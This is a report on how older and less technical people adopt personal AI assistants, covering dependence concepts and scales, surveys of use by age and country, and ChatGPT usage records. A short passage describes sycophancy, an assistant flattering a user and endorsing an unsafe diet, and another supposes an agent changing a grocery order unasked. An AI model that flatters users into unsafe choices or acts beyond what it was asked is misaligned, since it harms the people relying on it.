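# Personal AI Assistants Among Older and Less Technical Users: Adoption, Benefits and Dependence

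## What personal AI assistants do and what dependence on them means

A personal AI assistant is software that answers requests or carries out tasks for one person in ordinary language, by text or voice, so the user doesn't need to learn commands or read a manual. Most recent assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to produce text of its own. Older people, and people of any age with little technical skill, have started to ask these assistants what to cook, how to plan a week, what an official letter means and whether a symptom needs a doctor. The assistants can help, but researchers, relatives and quite a few older users also worry about what happens to people who hand over small decisions like these every day.

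### One request, four kinds of assistant

Suppose a 74-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes wants a week of dinners that will not spike her blood sugar. She could ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, a text or voice assistant that runs on a large language model. Within seconds it gives her seven menus and a shopping list, and she can then ask for less fish or smaller portions. She still has to shop, cook, and judge for herself whether the menus suit someone with diabetes.

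Her other options differ mainly in how much of the job they take on. A voice assistant, such as Alexa or Siri, is one she speaks to through a phone or speaker. Older versions do not use a large language model and work best with one short command at a time, so she could ask one to read a recipe aloud or set a timer, but she would have to plan the week's meals herself. An AI agent acts as well as advises. With access to her supermarket account, it could draw up the menus, fill the basket, book the delivery and pay. An AI companion is an assistant that people use mainly for company or emotional support. Replika, available since 2017, is an early example. A companion might well produce a menu if she asked, but she would mostly use it to chat about the dinner.

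In each case she is delegating, which means handing a decision, or the work of preparing it, to someone or something else. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes a more exact way to see how much she hands over. In 1986 the design researcher Donald Norman divided any computer task into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, planning the action, carrying it out, and then perceiving, interpreting and evaluating the result. The woman gives up the planning when she uses a chatbot, and the carrying out as well when she uses an agent. If the agent also checks that the right food arrived, she keeps little beyond the goal and the intention. Some designs also learn from a user's past behaviour what she is likely to want next. An agent that detected a high glucose reading and changed her grocery order unasked would have taken over the intention too.

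The four kinds overlap in practice. Mark, who kept a diary for AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), talks to an AI chat through his car's speakers on an hour-long commute. He has named it Buddy. In one conversation he gets the weather, ideas for the evening and the feeling that somebody is listening.

Any of them can also show personalisation and sycophancy. Personalisation means fitting answers to what the assistant has stored about the user. If the woman mentioned her diabetes in March, a recipe in June may come without sugar. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with its user and flatter her. If she writes that her neighbour's fruit-juice diet sounds sensible, a sycophantic assistant will give her reasons to think so. Personalisation makes the menus more useful and sycophancy makes them less safe, but the two may feel much the same to her.

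### Who the users are

Sources set the start of old age at different points. AARP, an American nonprofit organisation for people over 50, starts at 50. *Active Ageing*, a 2002 policy framework from the World Health Organization (WHO), uses 60. Many surveys start at 65, and some researchers focus mainly on people over 80. A finding about "older adults" can therefore describe office workers with teenage children or people who need help getting out of bed. WHO warned that chronological age is an imprecise marker, since people of the same age differ widely in health and in how much help they need.

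AARP sorts people aged 50 and over into three groups. The Active group (50–64) largely direct their own lives and quickly make AI part of their daily routine. The Supported group (65–79) notice changes in health or mobility and need some assistance and coordination. They use AI more cautiously, to lighten chores and keep track of their health. The Assisted group (80 and over) depend on regular help to go on living where they want to live, and they are the most reluctant to give up control to a machine. AARP adds that the groups are "not defined solely by age", but it labels each one with an age band. A fit woman of 82 who drives and does her own accounts would be in the Assisted group by age but the Active group by circumstance. The descriptions also rest on only 19 diary-keepers, so they show the range of older users but give little indication of how many belong to each group.

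Age, low technical skill, disability and lack of time often coincide, so people tend to treat them as one thing. AARP's participants show that they are separate. Ron, in the Supported group, calls himself a tech whiz. Carolyn is in the youngest group, but rheumatoid arthritis has damaged her fingers, and she speaks to her assistant when she does not want to type. Charles, who is over 80, finds most smart devices needlessly complicated, yet he had an AI draft his questions for a heat-pump installer and then compare the bids. A 45-year-old daughter who works full time and looks after a parent may have no difficulty with technology but little time. If a survey finds that people over 80 use assistants less than people aged 60, the cause could be poor eyesight, unfamiliarity, distrust or having nothing they want to ask, and a table that reports only age would not show which.

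### Autonomy and independence, reliance and dependence

Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own values. Independence is managing daily life without help from other people. Most people who lose some independence want to keep their autonomy, and they can. For example, a man who can no longer cook because of his hands can decide what he will eat and tell a neighbour how he likes it done, and she makes it. He depends on her for the cooking but is still autonomous. An connects this to relational autonomy, a concept from feminist philosophy and work on long-term care, in which a person can exercise autonomy by delegating a task to somebody who carries out their decision.

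People can also be independent and still lose say over their own lives, and assistants make this easier. A widower who lives alone with no carer might buy whatever the chatbot lists, cook it as instructed and stop asking himself whether he likes it. He would still be independent by any ordinary test. WHO describes independence as performing the functions of daily living with little or no help from others, and software does not count as one of the "others". By that definition, an older woman who replaces her son's weekly help with a chatbot becomes more independent, whether or not she keeps the same say over her own life.

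Independence is also easier to measure than autonomy. Professionals estimate independence by asking how much difficulty a person has with everyday activities such as bathing, eating, shopping, housework and meal preparation. WHO concedes that autonomy is "notoriously difficult to measure". Its definition depends on the *perceived* ability to control one's life, so a person who feels in charge counts as autonomous even if an assistant has narrowed her choices to three without her noticing. Following a review by the design scholar Miso Kim, An divides autonomy into four parts: the power to make decisions, the capacity to act on them, a sense of control, and responsible self-government among other people. The widower has lost the first but kept the second and probably the third.

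Older people do not necessarily use the words this way. AARP's participants used "independence" to mean both self-reliance and making one's own decisions. Albert, in the Active group, fears that AI "might help me too much" and leave him at its mercy in everything from cooking to buying clothes. He fears losing his autonomy at least as much as his ability to cope alone.

Reliance is regular use of an assistant for a task, whether or not the person could manage without it. Dependence is reliance that has eroded the person's other ways of doing the task, so that losing the assistant would leave them worse off than before they started using it. The comparison is with the time before they started because losing any useful tool leaves a person worse off than the day before. A woman with diabetes who asks a chatbot for a menu every Sunday, but could go back to the dozen dishes she has always cooked,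 relies on it. She would be dependent if, after three years, she had forgotten how to estimate the carbohydrate in a meal and let her appointments with the dietitian lapse. If the service then closed, she would be worse off than when she started.

A person can therefore be unable to do a task alone and still not be dependent in this sense. A blind man who has an assistant read his post aloud is not dependent on it if he can go back to the neighbour who used to read it to him when the assistant fails. He becomes dependent if the neighbour has got out of the habit of visiting.

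Much of the first kind of change happens through cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a list or an assistant, to reduce mental effort. People have always done this, and using a shopping list is harmless. It is unclear when offloading a task also removes the practice needed to maintain a skill.

### Measuring dependence

Dependence also differs by what the person gets from the assistant. Instrumental dependence is relying on it to get tasks done, including making decisions. Relational dependence is relying on it for company or emotional support. The harm people fear most from relational dependence is displacement, in which time or trust that would have gone to other people goes to the assistant. One man may need a chatbot to manage his bills but feel no attachment to it, while another pays his bills unaided but relies on a chatbot for company at night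 because he has nobody else to talk to.

Researchers have not agreed on terms for dependence on AI. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of "problematic" AI use and found that some studies of dependence defined it as addiction, others as compulsive use or overreliance, and several gave no definition. They regrouped the studies by what their questions measured and found three strands: compulsive use, cognitive reliance and emotional dependence. More than half of the studies drew on college or university students. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

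The questionnaire in *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) measures instrumental and relational dependence separately and avoids the vocabulary of addiction. The researchers tested 26 candidate statements on 526 British users with an average age of about 28 and kept twelve. Respondents think of the language model they use most and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. Six statements concern instrumental dependence, such as "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" and "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six concern relational dependence, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". One relational statement, that the respondent uses the model solely as a tool, is scored in reverse. Each set of six gives a total between 6 and 36.

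The reason for using two scores instead of one is statistical. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a model with two underlying tendencies fitted the pattern of answers far better than a model with one. The two tendencies are still closely related, sharing about half their variation in the British sample.

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, repeated the exercise with 386 people in Spain, whose average age was again 28. Two tendencies again fit the answers better than one, and here they shared only about a third of their variation. The fit was middling. One standard measure of misfit was 0.10, and researchers usually want 0.08 or less, although Tran and colleagues argue that this measure exaggerates misfit in small models like theirs. The study admitted only people who used a large language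 model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, yet the average score on each of the twelve statements was below the midpoint of the scale. The "go-to" statement averaged 2.9 in the Spanish sample and 3.9 in the British one. Nobody knows how much of that gap reflects language, culture or recruitment, so a single person's score means little without a comparison group.

In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) dropped the reverse-scored statement, leaving eleven statements, so Turkish totals cannot be compared directly with those from other versions. They also sought out people with more education, reasoning that using these models takes some digital literacy. That is sensible for testing a questionnaire, but it leaves out many of the people whose dependence worries families most.

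Even a well-made scale of this kind cannot show dependence in the sense that a person's alternatives have eroded. One of its instrumental statements describes turning to the model for decisions "even when I can make them myself with some effort". Someone who strongly agrees is reporting reliance with her ability intact, yet her score still rises. If she feels less confident without the model, she may have lost confidence, or she may never have had much and gained some from the assistant. Her answers come from a single moment and do not record what she could do before. Only one statement, about a reduced need to talk to others, comes near displacement, and it measures a feeling rather than the number of visits or phone calls.

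High scores do not establish harm either. Yankouskaya and colleagues do not assume that dependency is bad, and Tran and colleagues write that evidence linking it to worse wellbeing, thinking or social life is so far limited. In both samples, scores rose with trust in the model and a favourable attitude to AI, so the scale may partly measure enthusiasm.

Most of the British respondents were between 18 and 40, and Yankouskaya and colleagues call for separate validation among elderly people. In *Attached to the Algorithm*, Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) gave the scale to 515 university staff and students. They found no link between age and instrumental dependency, but younger adults scored higher on the relational half. University staff and students include few people like Charles, and probably none who cannot read their own post.

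In the British sample, users who both typed and talked to their model scored about five points higher on relational dependency than users who only typed. In the Spanish sample, that difference was no longer significant once Tran and colleagues controlled for other habits of use, so it may not be meaningful. The British result still deserves a follow-up among people who, like Carolyn, speak because typing is hard.

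What an older person could gain or lose from an assistant therefore depends on facts that a questionnaire score leaves out. These include how many older and less technical people use assistants, who they are, what they ask for, and why they ask a machine instead of asking a relative or a professional or working it out themselves. It also matters whether the help is good, for example with a diabetic's dinner or a pension letter, and whether, after a year or two, they can still do the task, still make the decision and still have visitors.

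## Surveys of who uses AI assistants and for what

About one in four Americans aged 65 or over now uses a chatbot, roughly twice the share in 2024. The estimate is from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Other organisations' figures for older Americans range from 15% to 80%, mostly because they counted different things.

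### Chatbot use at 65 and over

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 23% of people aged 65 and over "ever use" an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 12% in 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share rose from 25% to 42%. The sample included 1,290 people aged 65 and over, which gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points for that group, so sampling error is unlikely to explain its increase.

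Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, so a single try counted. The 2026 wording suggests continuing use and leaves out people who tried a chatbot and gave up. If the change had any effect, it probably made the growth look smaller than it was.

The table gives the share of all adults in each age group, in per cent, including those who use no chatbot.

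| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot, 2024 | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Use a chatbot, 2026 | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use one daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Very or extremely confident using one | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Search for information | 54 | 53 | 37 | 20 |
| Medical advice | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 |
| News | 15 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| Diet and fitness information | 30 | 25 | 14 | 7 |
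| Fun or entertainment | 33 | 36 | 20 | 7 |
| Emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Only 7% of people over 65 use a chatbot every day, and 6% feel very or extremely confident using one. Three in ten have heard nothing about chatbots.

The percentages for each purpose are low among people over 65 mainly because few of them use a chatbot at all. Among those who do, nearly half have asked for medical advice (11% of the age group, out of the 23% who use a chatbot), against about four in ten users in every younger group. The sample includes only about 300 older users, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that older users hold back from asking about their health. They are less likely to have sought emotional support, which about one in eleven users over 65 has done, compared with three in ten users under 30.

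A separate AARP poll found a similar figure for health. In the same month, AARP surveyed 1,031 Americans aged 50 and over through a panel that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruits at random. Among those who used AI, 41% had asked it a health question, but only 11% had given it a document such as a test result or an insurance statement.

Pew's 23% excludes some AI that older people encounter without opening a chatbot. In the same survey, 38% of people over 65 said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, another 14% were not sure whether they did, and 24% had a smart speaker.

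### Why the published figures range from 15% to 80%

The University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging found far higher use than Pew did a year later. In February 2025, it surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97, online and by phone, and 55% said they had used AI that they speak or type to. They had used it for entertainment (37%), information unrelated to health (30%), health information (14%), social connection (12%) and planning an activity such as a trip (9%).

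Brewer (2025), who worked on the Michigan poll, reports in *Older Americans are using AI* that half of the respondents had used a voice assistant in the past year and one in four had used a chatbot. Someone who only asks Alexa for the weather would count as an AI user in the Michigan poll but not in Pew's survey. The Michigan poll also includes people as young as 50, who tend to use AI more than those over 65. *Older Michiganders and AI*, from the Michigan Poll on Healthy Aging, covers a companion sample of 1,353 people from the state of Michigan and puts voice or text use at 63% among those aged 50 to 64 and 48% among those 65 and over.

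AARP's highest figure uses an even broader definition of AI use. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), eight in ten adults over 50 report having used "some form of AI". The survey asked people to rate their skill with AI, and the figure counts everyone who did not answer that they had never used it. AARP appears to have collected the data a year before publishing them, since the skill ratings match, to the percentage point, those from its online survey of January 2025, which included 1,148 people over 50. The most common form of AI in that survey was predictive text and auto-correction, which 48% used, so the eight in ten could include people who have never asked an AI a question.

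AARP also runs a yearly technology survey, and its headline series is closer to Pew's. It reported that generative AI use among people over 50 doubled from 9% in 2023 to 18% in 2024, then reached 30% in autumn 2025, although by then AARP called the measure "AI usage". The same 2025 survey found that 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. *The tech habits defining adults 50 plus in 2026* (2026), from AgeTech Collaborative from AARP, gives 15% for generative AI apps. The survey therefore produced 30%, 19% and 15%, depending on whether people thought about AI in general, named products or apps on their phones.

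| Survey | Fieldwork | Age | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARP | January 2025 | 50+ | Any form of AI | about 80% |
| National Poll on Healthy Aging | February 2025 | 50+ | Voice or text AI, ever | 55% |
| Brewer, same poll | February 2025 | 50+ | Chatbot, past year | about 25% |
| AARP | Autumn 2025 | 50+ | AI | 30% |
| AARP | Autumn 2025 | 50+ | Platforms such as ChatGPT | 19% |
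| AgeTech Collaborative from AARP | Autumn 2025 | 50+ | Generative AI apps | 15% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 65+ | Chatbot | 23% |

Pew puts chatbot use at 42% for ages 50 to 64 and 23% for 65 and over. The two groups must be about equal in size, because Pew's ChatGPT figure for everyone over 50 (28%) is midway between its figures for the two groups (37% and 19%). Chatbot use among everyone over 50 would therefore be about a third. Most of the disagreement between the surveys disappears when they are compared only on chatbot use among people over 50, which was about a quarter in early 2025 and about a third a year later. AARP's 19% is lower than that trend would suggest, possibly because people who use Gemini or Meta AI might not think of them as platforms "such as ChatGPT".

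In the blog post *AARP 2026 Tech Trends*, an industry analyst objects to AARP's lower age limit of 50. Pew's results support the objection, since people aged 50 to 64 are nearly twice as likely as people over 65 to use a chatbot and nearly three times as likely to use one daily. Pew's figures also provide little information about people in their eighties, because its oldest group has no upper age limit.

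The results also depend on who agrees to answer. Pew invites people at random by post, but after refusals and dropouts over the years, only 3% of those it originally approached end up in a survey like this one. It conducted 4,930 of the interviews online and only 189 by phone, and it excludes people who live in institutions, a group that would include many nursing-home residents. Pew weights its results so that frequent and infrequent internet users appear in the right proportions, but weighting cannot represent people the survey excludes, and it may not fully correct for overrepresenting people who like answering surveys online.

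### Income, education and disability

Use also varies with income and education, though in Pew's and Michigan's figures it varies more with age. Among Americans of all ages, Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of people with lower incomes used a chatbot, compared with 49% of those with middle incomes and 66% of those with upper incomes. The 25-point gap between the lower and upper income groups is smaller than the 43-point gap between the youngest and oldest age groups. In the Michigan state sample, where everyone was over 50, 63% of people with a four-year degree had used voice or text AI, compared with 52% of those without one. Use was 63% in households with incomes above $60,000 a year and 49% in those below. This 14-point gap is nearly as large as the 15-point gap between people under and over 65.

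These comparisons take one characteristic at a time. Older Americans have lower incomes and fewer degrees on average, so some of the age gap may be due to schooling or money, and the published figures do not separate these effects. Brewer reports that people in better health were more likely to have used voice assistants and AI home-security devices. In the national poll, 29% of people in fair or poor physical health, who might gain most from help at home, were interested in using AI day to day, compared with 36% of healthier people.

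In the Michigan Poll on Healthy Aging, 42% of people over 50 whose disability limits their daily activities had at least some trust in AI-generated information, compared with 55% of others over 50. Pew breaks down chatbot use by sex, race, age, income and political party, but not by education, disability or whether people live alone.

Published results even less often include whether users live alone, although this bears directly on the question of company. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study of 427 people aged 60 to 89 in China, recorded both living arrangements and education. Sixty-seven participants lived alone. Overall, 168 participants (39%) used conversational AI for company. This share is far above any national estimate and should not be read as one. It was 27% among the 111 participants who had finished primary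 school at most and 49% among the 47 with a college education. The rise with education is interesting because people often imagine typical users of companions as lonely and poorly educated.

Family caregivers are another group whose skills vary widely. Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, related American caregivers' chatbot use to their internet literacy and cognitive ability. These measures come much closer to identifying "less technical" users than age does.

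People who don't use chatbots cite lack of interest more often than lack of skill. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users of all ages for their reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, privacy for 54% and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29% and a minor one for another 26%. About two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year. The 29% could be too low, because people may find it easier to say they aren't interested than to say they don't know how.

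### Britain, South Korea, Japan and China

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over in autumn 2025, online and face to face. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% used AI tools, rising to 79% among those aged 16 to 24. Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) gave a figure of 31% a year earlier, but Ofcom has changed its method and warns that trends are only indicative. Among AI users, 12% used the tools for conversation.

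*Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a much smaller survey of older British people, found that 27 of 194 older adults (13.9%) used a generative AI tool, as did 13 of 92 people (14.1%) with dementia or mild cognitive impairment (a measurable loss of memory or thinking that falls short of dementia). The rates are almost identical, but 13 users are too few for a firm comparison. Most users turned to the tools less than once a month, usually for up to ten minutes at a time. More than two-thirds of participants who answered said they would consider using them in future, showing far more interest than the American non-users Pew surveyed.

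Estimates of AI use in South Korea depend heavily on whom the survey reaches. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) found that 79% of "online adults" there had used AI tools in the past year. The government's household survey of 50,750 people, as reported by Digital Today, put generative AI use at 44.5% in 2025. The gap is partly due to timing and to the government survey's inclusion of children from the age of three. But a sample of online adults also leaves out the people who find technology hardest. The government survey also found that 67% had used "AI services" in areas such as housing and transport, so in Korea, as with AARP, a broad definition of AI use adds more than 20 points.

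In Seoul, interviewers visited 5,500 residents at home, including 2,500 aged 55 and over. The Korea Times reported in *AI use triples among Seoul residents, but generational divide persists* (2026) that 12.2% of the older group had used generative AI, compared with 63.9% of younger adults. The older group's rate is much lower than American figures for roughly the same ages, probably in part because home interviews include people who would never answer an online poll. Nearly everybody in Seoul uses digital kiosks. Among older residents, 71.7% used them, but nearly two-thirds reported significant difficulty, citing confusing menus and the queue building up behind them.

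*個人におけるAI利用* (2026), a white-paper chapter on individual use of AI from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that 33.5% of people aged 60 to 69 in Japan had ever used a generative AI service, compared with 45.2% in Germany, 51.0% in the United States and 86.5% in China. The survey did not cover anyone over 69. The ranking may be right, but the percentages look too high. Pew's results imply that well under half of Americans in their sixties use a chatbot, and the ministry's broader definition (any generative service, ever) probably explains only part of the difference.

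Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives an official count of 602 million generative AI users in China in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. Newsgd, citing an official study from earlier that year, reports that people under 40 made up 74.6% of users. These figures make it unlikely that 86.5% of Chinese people in their sixties use generative AI, as the Japanese ministry's survey would suggest. The Chinese respondents in that survey must have been much more comfortable online than most people their age.

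The Japanese survey contains the question closest to everyday delegation, which asked whether people regularly used AI for advice on everyday actions and judgements. In Japan, 4.4% of people in their sixties did, compared with 25.7% of those aged 15 to 19. Among people in their sixties, 17.0% regularly used AI to understand information and only 1.5% for everyday conversation. If the sample leans towards keen internet users, the true figures are lower. China's official report measures a related but broader kind of use. *Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage* (Cao, 2026) reports that 184 million people there used AI as a personal assistant and 457 million used it to answer questions.

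### What older people worry about

Losing human contact is one of older people's most common fears about AI. In AARP's January 2025 data, 68% of people over 50 agreed that AI could reduce meaningful human interaction in important areas of life, 73% thought it was advancing faster than ethical policies, 64% worried about jobs, and 51% considered it insecure or unsafe. Only 38% were interested in AI for emotional support, while 74% liked the idea of AI translation.

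The 68% agreed with a statement about society in general, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of older Americans expect to see less of their own families. Pew also asked chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt their own relationships with other people. Of users of all ages, 72% said neither, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt, and the pattern differed little by age. Older people may well be right to fear the general trend, but so far few users of any age report that chatbots have hurt their own relationships.

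Many older adults are concerned about accuracy and privacy. In the national Michigan poll, half of the respondents lacked confidence that they could recognise incorrect information from AI, and 92% wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI. Among those who had used AI for health information, 47% thought people were better at providing it and 10% thought AI was. In AARP's February 2026 poll, 69% were uncomfortable sharing health information with a health-specific AI tool, most commonly because they would rather have a doctor explain their health.

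In the national Michigan poll, 70% of people who had used AI trusted it, compared with 34% of those who had not. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it, and a single poll can't show which. If use does build trust, some of that trust may be unwarranted. Only 57% of users felt confident that they could spot an error, so at least some users trust AI without being sure they could catch its mistakes.

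Surveys differ on whether older people worry more about AI than younger people do. In Seoul, 30.1% of residents over 55 expressed significant worry about AI, compared with 9.3% of younger adults. In the United States, Pew found that 37% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 28% of people over 65. The older Americans were less sure, and 29% of them gave no prediction either way.

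### What people ask, and whether it changes them

All these figures depend on what people remember, notice and are willing to admit. Someone who reads an AI summary without recognising it won't report it, and the 14% of older Americans who were unsure whether they read such summaries are probably only some of the people who miss them. Emotional uses in particular could be underreported, because people may be embarrassed to admit to them even in an anonymous survey.

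The categories are also very broad. "Medical advice" covers both asking what a word on a prescription means and asking whether chest pain can wait until Monday, and Pew counts these requests the same way despite their very different risks. Pew's figures don't show whether people followed the assistant's answer, checked it with a pharmacist or ignored it. Records of what people type into ChatGPT can show the actual requests, and diaries, such as those 19 people kept for AARP, can show what happened afterwards.

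Surveys are weakest at showing how people change over time. Pew's figures for 2024 and 2026 describe the whole age group at two dates and do not track the same people. A 70-year-old who tells Pew that chatbots neither help nor hurt her relationships has to guess what her life would be like without them, and she may not have noticed that she phones her sister less often. Satisfaction figures have a similar flaw. In the national Michigan poll, 80% of those who had used a voice assistant in the past year found it beneficial for living independently and safely, but that figure leaves out anyone who had stopped using one before then.

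## Records of real conversations

The companies that run chatbots keep the conversations, so researchers who work with those companies can count requests without relying on users' memories. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, far too many to read, and most users would not want a stranger reading theirs. Researchers therefore have a language model sort the messages into categories, and they publish only the totals.

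### How a model sorts the messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, took one random message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A program removed names and other identifying details, and no one on the research team saw the messages. A language model labeled each message by following written instructions. It also read up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a request like "10 more" can't be understood by itself.

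To check the labels, the researchers had the model use the same instructions to label a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. The model's labels closely matched the judgements of people who read the same conversations, but both were guesses about what a user wanted, based on a few lines of text.

Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. People may be most likely to delete conversations on embarrassing subjects, and the sample may miss less technical users who never log in because they struggle with accounts and passwords.

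One account can also serve more than one person. If a daughter types her father's question about his medication into her own ChatGPT account, the message is recorded under her age. This could be common. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* gives an OpenAI estimate that in October 2026 Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for somebody else. Many of those will be about children. But an older man who gets a chatbot's advice only through his daughter never appears in the records as an older user, however much he relies on it.

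### What people ask ChatGPT for

Chatterji and colleagues grouped 24 detailed message labels into seven topics. By mid-2025 the largest was Practical Guidance, with about 29% of messages, followed by Seeking Information and Writing with 24% each. Practical Guidance is advice fitted to the user, such as a workout plan for their age and fitness. Seeking Information covers facts that are the same for everyone.

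The small decisions that older people hand over fall under several of these topics. A recipe counts as Seeking Information, while advice on eating for one's health would probably be Practical Guidance. A request to summarise a pension letter belongs under Writing, but it might go under Multimedia, which includes analysing images, if the user photographs the letter. So no single topic's share measures the share of everyday decisions. Practical Guidance is a particularly poor measure, because more than a third of it is tutoring or teaching. How-to advice makes up another 30% of Practical Guidance, or 8.5% of all messages.

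The researchers also labelled each message by what the user wanted. About 49% of messages were Asking (seeking information or advice), 40% were Doing (having ChatGPT produce something, such as an email or a plan) and 11% were Expressing (neither).

The share of Doing doesn't measure how much people delegate, because a request can get either label whether the user keeps a decision or leaves it to ChatGPT. In one of the paper's examples, a question about recovering from a sports injury is Asking, while a request for a recovery plan to print out is Doing. By the same rule, a woman with diabetes would be Asking if she typed "what should I have for dinner?" and Doing if she requested a week of menus. She might cook the suggested dinner without a thought but rewrite half of the menus. A man who has ChatGPT make his letter of complaint more formal is also Doing, although he decided everything in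 it himself.

Chatterji and colleagues came closer to counting decisions when they matched messages to a list of job activities that the US Department of Labor supports. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" accounted for 8.5% of all messages and "Providing Consultation and Advice" for 9.2%. But the list describes jobs, so it is a poor fit for everyday questions, such as what to have for dinner.

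### Less work, more daily life

OpenAI now updates these figures in its Signals series. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the series covers only accounts that individuals manage, leaving out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it understates use for work. The October 2026 release classifies a million requests a month using the instructions from the 2025 study. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined all 24 files in that release. The table gives shares of consumer requests, in per cent, for users of all ages and countries.

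| | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Writing | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Technical help | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Images and other media | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Related to work | 51.6 | 32.2 |
| Sent by users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3 | 30.6 |
| Sent by users aged 65 and over | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025, though mostly because writing shrank.

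Chatterji and colleagues estimate that work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million a day to 716 million, while other messages rose eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Most of the shift toward non-work use came from people who already had accounts.

That is what growing reliance would look like, and it is the closest the published records come to following people over time. Messages per active user also rose in every group of users who signed up at the same time. But that average covers only people who were still active in a given week, so it would rise if light users quit and heavy users stayed, even if the people who stayed sent no more messages than before.

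Figures from the two OpenAI series cannot be compared directly, because OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged its sample (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The 2025 study put work at 27% of messages in June 2025, and more than a year later Signals put it at 32.2%, but the share of work fell within each series.

### Older users in the records

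Users aged 65 and over tripled their share of requests between July 2024 and September 2026, but only to 2.7%. The total number of messages grew more than fivefold in the first year alone, so older users probably sent at least fifteen times as many requests at the end of the period as at the start. That share isn't comparable with Pew's finding that 23% of Americans over 65 use a chatbot, because Signals covers the whole world and counts messages rather than people, which gives heavy users more weight.

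In the 2025 study, users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from people who had given their age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 gained share in the first quarter of 2026 but that under-35s still sent the most messages. The topic shares for all users therefore mostly describe people under 35.

The clearest difference by age is in work. In the 2025 study, about 23% of messages from users under 26 were related to work, and the share rose with age until it dropped to 16% among users aged 66 and over, probably because many of them are retired. Some of that 16% may not be paid work, since the model only judged whether a message seemed likely to be part of a job, and it could easily have counted a retired man writing the minutes of his bowls club.

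People aged 55 and over used to send 6% of ChatGPT messages in the United States, and OpenAI's *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life* reports that their share has since grown. They increasingly use ChatGPT for practical guidance, finding information and writing. These are also the three largest topics among all users, so at this level of detail older people's use looks much like everyone else's.

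The same post from September 2026 gives more specific examples of how ChatGPT can help older people, including planning a trip, understanding a confusing letter or bill and spotting a possible scam. OpenAI wrote it to announce free workshops for 1,000 older adults in ten cities, and it doesn't give counts for these uses. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* roughly estimates that people of all ages around the world send about 15 million messages a month to check for scams, or about one message in 5,000 at the volume of June 2025. People don't need such a check often, though, and a single one can protect someone's savings.

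OpenAI's privacy measures make older users harder to study than younger ones. According to Rijo, the company adds random noise to every figure in Signals and withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer requests. Users over 65 account for about 27,000 of the million requests in the latest monthly sample. That is plenty for a worldwide total, but it leaves few requests for studying what older people in one country ask about one subject.

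### The Rutgers panel

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collects ChatGPT records directly from users, so it doesn't depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish about its own product. An opt-in panel in the United States shared its conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and the published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model classified each conversation by main subject, using the user's messages and a list of 28 subjects.

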